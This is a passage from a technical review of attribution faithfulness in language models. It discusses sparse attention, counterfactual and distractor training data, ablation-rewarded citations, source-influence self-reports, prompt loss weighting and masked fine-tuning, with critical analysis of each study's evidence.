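Sparsemax made attention a better guide to the important vectors on two of the three datasets, but a worse guide to the important words on all three. When the researchers measured importance by ablating words instead of using gradients, attention correlated weakly with word importance for both functions (0.05 to 0.33), and sparsemax made no consistent difference.

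Meister and colleagues also varied the sparsity of attention with a parameter $\lambda$, where higher values mean more zeros, and computed the entropy of the attribution over input words. They write that this entropy rises as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report between $\lambda$ and the entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which means that the entropy falls. If the correlations are right, sparse attention did concentrate the attribution maps somewhat, although the entropy remained high. The study is therefore good evidence that sparse attention doesn't guarantee a sparse map, but not that it makes maps more spread out.

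Part of this objection doesn't apply to sparse post-training. A BiLSTM mixes information from different words before attention selects anything, so sparse attention can't prevent the mixing. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, which Draye and colleagues make sparse in every layer. If no chain of open gates leads from a word to the position that produces the answer, that word's content can't reach the answer.

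A small percentage of open gates can still connect almost every pair of positions. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so if 0.44 percent of the connections that the causal mask allows are open, each pair of positions has an average of 4.5 open connections. Chains of connections across layers add many more routes. If every position keeps its own vector and reads just one other position in each layer, the number of paths to the last position doubles with each layer and reaches 4,096 after twelve.

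Closed gates don't fully remove a token's influence either. In the formula above, softmax divides the attention among all the tokens before the gates set some of the weights to zero, so tokens behind closed gates still lower the weights of the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than each of 99 others before softmax, and only its gate is open. Its weight is 0.60. Deleting 50 of the other tokens raises that weight to 0.75, which may change the answer. The attribution method that Draye and colleagues use treats the attention weights as fixed, so it gives the tokens behind closed gates a score of exactly zero, whereas an ablation map would give them nonzero scores.

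A simpler circuit has fewer components, but it doesn't necessarily read from fewer words, so its attribution map may be no more concentrated. In the prompt about opposites, five heads in the sparse model carry information from "large" to the answer. If the forty heads in the original model also all read from "large", both models have the same highly concentrated attribution map. Conversely, a small circuit can have a spread-out map, as when a single head reads from all twelve invoices to count the overdue ones.

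Draye and colleagues did not measure the spread over input tokens, so it is an open question whether sparse post-training produces sparser attribution maps. A quick check would be to follow the open gates backwards from the answer and count the input tokens they reach. If they reached only 20 of 512, the map could hardly spread far, except through the softmax denominator. We could infer little about the map from the sparse attention patterns if the gates reached nearly all of the tokens.

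The full test would compare ablation maps of the original model, the sparse model and a placebo model trained on the same text without the sparsity term, using the same prompts and target responses. The prompts should include long documents with marked evidence, because the circuit experiments used short prompts whose answers depend mostly on one or two words. If the sparse model's maps have lower entropy than the placebo's and replacing the evidence still changes the answer, sparse attention has made the model rely on fewer words. If the entropy is the same, the method has simplified the route from the words to the answer but not reduced how many words the answer depends on.

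## Choosing training data and targets that tie answers to evidence

A developer can also keep the standard architecture and training procedure but choose examples that are hard to answer correctly without the evidence. They can change the prompts, the responses, or how much each kind of token and text counts in training. Researchers have tested most of these options only for accuracy, so their effect on attribution maps is largely inferred.

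### Distractor documents

Many deployed models answer questions using documents that a search system retrieves and adds to the prompt, and some of those documents are irrelevant. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this situation in the training data. A typical prompt contained a question, a document with the answer, and four distractor documents. The target response, written with the help of GPT-4, quoted the relevant passage word for word and reasoned from it to the answer.

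The table compares Llama-2 7B after this training with the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers without documents. HotpotQA contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other two tests require calls to software libraries.

| Training | Documents at test time? | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers only | No | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 |
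| Questions and answers only | Yes | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | Yes | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 |
| RAFT, answers without reasoning or quotations | Yes | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 |

A model fine-tuned without documents did worse on all three tests when it was given documents, so this kind of SFT didn't teach it to use them. RAFT did much better on two of the tests, but on Torch Hub a model given no documents did just as well. The test questions concern the same document collection as the training questions, and a model can answer many of them correctly from parametric knowledge, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the RAFT model uses the documents.

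Zhang and colleagues encouraged some memorisation by removing the relevant document from a share of the training prompts but keeping the response. The model could then learn the response only by storing the answer in its weights. Keeping the document in 40, 60 or 100 percent of prompts worked best, depending on the dataset. Removing documents may improve accuracy on a fixed collection, but it makes the attribution map less likely to point to the evidence. For a map that does, the response to a prompt without the relevant document should be that the documents don't contain the answer.

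Training with distractor documents generally worked better than training with only the relevant document, and the best number of distractors was between one and three in the three datasets tested. The main drawbacks are the longer prompts and the need for GPT-4 responses. The researchers didn't compute attribution maps.

### Contexts that change the answer

Distractors make it harder to find the evidence, but they don't stop the model from memorising the answer. Pairs of counterfactual examples do. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "The pump has a three-year warranty", and the question is how long the warranty lasts. A second copy of the manual has "five-year" in that sentence and is otherwise identical, and its example response is "five years". The loss on the number depends on how the model gets its answer:

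| Source of the answer | Loss, original manual only | Average loss, both manuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory, with 0.99 on "three" and 0.01 on "five" | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| An even guess between "three" and "five" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The warranty sentence, with 0.99 on the right number | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the original manual alone, memorising and reading have the same loss. With both manuals, a model that ignores the sentence has to give the same probabilities twice. If it gives "three" a probability of $p$, its average loss is at least

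$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\big] \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69 .$$

Only a model that uses the sentence can do better.

A low loss on the pair also guarantees that an ablation replacing "three" with "five" has a large effect, moving the log-odds between the two answers from 4.6 to −4.6. Deleting the sentence may have much less effect, because the model could still answer "three" from memory.

If the manual states the pump's warranty twice, both mentions have to change between the two versions in the pair. If the manual contains only one number of years, the model can learn to copy that number without using the words that show what it refers to. Adding a battery with its own warranty prevents this, as long as the battery's number varies independently of the pump's. If the two numbers always swapped places, the model could work out the pump's warranty from the battery sentence by elimination.

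Each question needs at least two examples, and someone has to check that the altered text is consistent. Training on altered text could also teach the model to believe false text. In Goyal and colleagues' study, adding counterfactual examples reduced ordinary reading comprehension. Private or invented facts, such as the warranty of a fictional pump, should be safer than false statements about real capitals. The study measured answers, so whether such pairs concentrate the attribution map is still untested.

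### Removing misleading words

Instead of adding distractors, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, look for words already in the prompt that mislead a small model. They train the small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), and start from problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For each prompt token, they compute the size of the loss gradient in both models, rescale each model's values to run from 0 to 1, and subtract:

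$$\Delta_i = \hat g_i^{\,\text{teacher}} - \hat g_i^{\,\text{student}} .$$

A strongly negative $\Delta_i$ marks a token that the student is sensitive to but the teacher isn't. The researchers also rescale these differences to between 0 and 1, and select tokens below a threshold of about 0.05 to 0.15. Since the lowest difference always becomes 0, almost every prompt has at least one candidate, even if the two models nearly agree. A second condition is therefore important: both models must answer correctly with the token removed.

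The student then learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on both the original prompt $X$ and the prompt without a misleading span $A$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\Vert\, p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X \setminus A)\,\Vert\, p_S(y \mid X \setminus A)\big).$$

This is close to training an attribution score. If the student matched the teacher perfectly on both prompts, removing the span would change the log-probability of every response by the same amount in both models. The student's ablation score for the span would then equal the teacher's, and training would not require computing a gradient of a gradient.

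Llama 3.2 3B averaged 50.3 percent on three mathematics benchmarks after ordinary imitation of the teacher, 51.9 percent with the pruned prompts, and 53.2 percent when the researchers also removed misleading spans from the earlier part of the response. Removing the same number of random tokens led to lower scores than ordinary imitation on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens matters. Removing all the misleading spans at once worked less well than removing one at a time, probably because it left broken sentences.

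There is much less evidence about what the student uses. Guo and colleagues show the change in attention for one mathematics problem, where their student attended more to the requirement that all roots "are real". They report no ablation scores for the trained student, although the training data contain the prompt pairs needed to compute them. The method also requires gradients from a teacher with 70 or 72 billion parameters, and they tested it only on mathematics and code, not on long documents.

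### Citations rewarded by ablation

Training responses can also name the evidence. In RAFT, a model trained on responses with reasoning and quotations scored 9.7 points higher on HotpotQA than one trained on bare answers, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the reasoning. A quotation doesn't prove that the model used the passage, since the model can produce the answer from memory and then find a matching sentence.

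Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablation to choose better citations. The model writes a statement $r$ and then the numbers of the sentences it cites. If $C$ is the context and $E$ the cited sentences, the reward for the citation is the sum of two differences:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

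Suppose the statement has a probability of 0.50 when the context contains only the cited sentence, and 0.05 when it contains everything except that sentence. The reward is the log of the ratio, ln 10, or about 2.3. If the cited sentence is irrelevant, the two probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.60, which gives a reward of about −3.4. If two sentences state the same fact, citing only one gives a reward near zero because the other still supports the statement. Citing both gives the full reward.

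The reward doesn't favour short citations, however. Adding five irrelevant sentences to a correct citation would leave the reward at about 2.3. The researchers therefore exclude most candidates with more than 384 cited tokens. If the worse response in a training pair cites less than the better one, they also add random nearby citations to it, so that the model can't just learn to cite more. With this balancing, the citation F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5, and the average length of the cited text across all datasets nearly doubled.

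Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to cite through SFT. They sampled ten citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer it over the original, using a method similar to DPO. Training on about 2,000 documents with questions was enough to raise the average F1 over five datasets from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations again at test time raised it to 79.1. Answer quality hardly changed (69.6 before, 69.8 after). Ordinary SFT on the selected citations achieved more than half of the gain on HotpotQA, reaching an F1 of 68.4.

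GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The reward does measure influence, but the preferred and rejected responses contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. The training therefore mainly teaches the model to cite the sentences it uses, not to use different ones. If the model has memorized a fact, removing any sentence changes little, so no citation earns much reward. A developer could find such statements by looking for those whose best citation still earns a low reward.

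Scoring a citation takes two forward passes. Removing duplicates left about five candidates per statement, so selecting one takes about ten passes, which are no longer necessary once the model is trained.

### Explanations next to labels

A classifier's training responses can include an explanation as well as a label. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, used QLoRA to train Mistral 7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Other language models supplied the ratings and explanations. Adding explanations lowered the loss on the ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. In a mixed dataset, the mean squared error for naturalness fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117 on conversations rated by human experts. Explanations of 25 to 50 words gave most of the benefit.

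The researchers also replaced the explanations with random words taken from the real ones, in random order. Models trained on these did worse than models trained on real explanations but better than models trained on ratings alone. Random dictionary words helped less consistently. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more text to predict, which slows overfitting to the ratings. This makes it doubtful that explanations help by drawing the model's attention to the relevant words. A lower error can't show that the model relies on better evidence, because partly meaningless explanations lower it too.

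Shah and colleagues also compared the LoRA weights after training with and without explanations. The difference was often largest in the query matrices, and they infer that explanations improve attention to relevant tokens. However, a change in these matrices shows only that attention may have changed, not which tokens it moved to. They also report higher entropy in the late layers, followed by lower entropy in the last one. This entropy is computed over the model's vocabulary predictions, so it measures uncertainty about the next token, not how widely an attribution map is spread.

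Explanations add text to generate and train on. If the model writes the explanation before the label, the label can also depend on the prompt through the explanation. A direct map of the label might then highlight the explanation, and tracing the explanation back to the prompt would require a method like Walker and Ewetz's.

### What the model reports and what it used

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether an outside source had influenced their answers. The source could be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. The model answers the question and ends with a line that names the source it relied on, or "none".

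The researchers' method, CREDIT, gets its training labels from a removal test. If the model gives the answer that the source suggests, it answers the same question four more times without the source. If the suggested answer appears at most once, the source was influential. If it appears three or four times, the model didn't need the source. The researchers discard cases with two matches. They then correct the final line of the model's original response, leave its reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the result with LoRA.

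The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential sources that the model credits and the share of other sources that it doesn't. Chance is 0.50. For user suggestions, the results were:

| Model | All answers, before and after | Answers that agree with the suggestion, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49, 0.86 | 0.49, 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.68, 0.82 |
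| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60, 0.87 | 0.64, 0.74 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers but only 0.50 on answers that agree with the suggestion. Eleven untrained frontier models scored at most 0.66 on a larger question set. GPT-5.5, for example, credited 55 percent of the suggestions that influenced its answer and 23 percent of those that made no difference.

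The final line is the model's own statement, not an attribution map. The removal test is much closer to a map because it measures the effect of changing the input, though only for a whole source. CREDIT trains the model to predict the result of that test, but the training responses keep their original answers, and Zhou and colleagues note that the training doesn't reduce a source's influence. A model could therefore report its sources more accurately while the attribution map of its answer stays just as spread out.

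The statement can also be wrong. After training, Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six cases. Of 50 false credits the researchers examined, 48 named information the model hadn't needed. When the reasoning contained a draft of the statement, the final version contradicted that draft in 26 percent of responses, up from 2 percent before training.

The training data have to cover several kinds of source. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its balanced accuracy for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nobody. Training it to mention influence in its reasoning didn't improve its final answers, which still scored 0.50, compared with 0.74 for the reasoning.

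The labels require four extra answers for every source, and the whole study took about 650 GPU-hours. Once trained, the model outputs its sources without any reruns, but the removal test is still necessary for checking important answers.

### Loss on the prompt

SFT usually computes the loss only on the response. Some researchers add the prompt, with separate weights for the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

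$N$ is the number of tokens with a nonzero weight. Ordinary SFT has $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave both prompt and response tokens a weight of 1 in the loss but excluded the chat markers. This helped most when the prompts were much longer than the responses, or when there were few examples. On one such dataset, Llama-2 7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 4.4 to 9.8 percent. On LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at about 33 percent. The researchers attribute the gains to less overfitting, since the loss was higher on the training data and lower on new data.

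Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied both weights in steps of 0.2 for five models and three datasets. The best setting beat ordinary SFT by a relative 6.55 percent on average. This probably overstates the benefit, because the best of 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. Even if all the settings were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the best of 35 would still score about two standard deviations above average. But the gain was over 10 percent in six of the 15 cases, and noise is less likely to explain gains of that size.

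Loss on the prompt teaches the model to predict the manual's next word, not to use the warranty sentence, so it doesn't directly tie the answer to the evidence. With long prompts, it can also outweigh the loss on the response. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the response has 20, equal weights give the response 2 percent of the total weight. Lowering $\lambda_p$ to 0.2 raises this to 9 percent. The method needs little extra compute, but finding good weights takes several training runs. Both studies report benchmark scores and the effects of overfitting, but not attribution.

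### Long examples and general text

Given the earlier softmax arithmetic, short training examples may not prepare a model for long documents. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) took a Llama-3 8B model that could already read long contexts and fine-tuned it separately on five datasets, two with short examples and three with long ones, using a billion tokens per run. On short tasks, the three models trained on long examples averaged between 57.8 and 58.3 percent, while the two trained on short ones averaged 53.4 and 57.5 percent.

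Zheng and colleagues then put a false statement into the prompt, for example that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang is in the USA, and asked whether the city is in China. A model trained on short chats gave the true answer 99.8 percent of the time, and one trained on long documents did so 50 percent of the time. They conclude that training on short examples makes a model favour its parametric knowledge, while training on long ones makes it favour the context. But a model that always believed the false statement would score near 0, so 50 percent could also mean that the model was confused.

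The two datasets also differed in task. The short one, UltraChat, consists of general conversations, while the long one, ChatQA2, trains models to answer questions from documents, so the type of task could explain the result. Training on the same ChatQA2 questions with each document cut down to the relevant passage would separate the effect of length from that of task. Mixing both datasets moved the model gradually between the two behaviours, and an even mix did best on school mathematics.

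Fine-tuning also changed attention. The researchers scored each head by how often it attended most to the token the model was copying. Of the heads that did this regularly, 35 did it more after training on ChatQA2 and 11 did it more after training on UltraChat. In many middle and late layers, the ChatQA2 model's attention was more concentrated while it wrote its answer but more spread out while it reasoned. Penalising spread throughout the response might therefore interfere with the reasoning. The researchers measured attention, so attribution maps could look different.

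Mixing in general text addresses a different problem, which is that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in a model's internal vectors even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' vectors on the first few tokens of unrelated web texts before and after such fine-tuning. The average difference revealed the subject. When they added this difference to the vectors of a model trained on false baking advice, for example, the model wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated requests.

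They suspect overfitting, because a constant push towards the subject lowers the loss when every example is about that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's vectors along the direction of this push with the base model's values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data but fell on ordinary text in two of three models.

If fine-tuning raises an answer's log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt, it could distort the attribution map. Suppose the evidence raises the answer's log-odds from 0 to 4. Deleting it then lowers the log-probability by 0.68. If fine-tuning adds a constant 3 to the log-odds, deleting the evidence lowers the log-probability by only 0.05, so small errors elsewhere in the map matter much more. Measured in log-odds, the evidence scores 4 in both cases.

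Adding one general text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With two general texts for every example, the added difference had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Mixing in general texts requires more training data and weakens learning of the intended facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues measured activations, not attribution. A comparison of attribution maps should use log-odds and score the same answers for models trained with and without the general texts.

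### Training a model so that its maps can be checked

Masking words during fine-tuning can make attribution maps easier to test, because masked text is then no longer unusual for the model. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in masked words, on 16 classification datasets. They left half of the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and masked that share of the tokens at random.

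They then run a deletion test that recomputes the map after each round of masking, and compare the results with random masking. At every step, they check that the input still counts as normal by using a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors with those for randomly masked validation texts.

Unlike most of the work above, this study tests attribution directly. Of the nine attribution methods tested, those that use masking became consistently more faithful, and some gradient methods also improved. The approach requires a modified fine-tuning run, but the model doesn't have to be retrained for every test. Earlier approaches did retrain it, so they tested a different model from the one in use.

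A faithful map can still be spread out, and this training might encourage spreading. With a masking rate drawn evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a single clue is missing from half of the masked texts on average. If any one of three words is enough to reveal the answer, all three are missing from only a quarter. A model that can use any of the three therefore gets a lower loss than one that relies on a single word. Madsen and colleagues did not aim to concentrate the maps, so a developer who adopts their method should measure spread separately.

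When the method is applied to generated answers, the target response should change whenever the mask hides the evidence. With the warranty sentence masked, the target should say that the manual doesn't give the warranty. Keeping "three years" as the target teaches the model to memorise the answer, as in the RAFT examples without the relevant document.

Masked fine-tuning also complicates comparisons with the base model, because masked text may still be out of distribution for that model. Part of any difference between the two models' attribution maps would then come from the masking. A placebo model trained with the same masking on other data would be a fairer reference.
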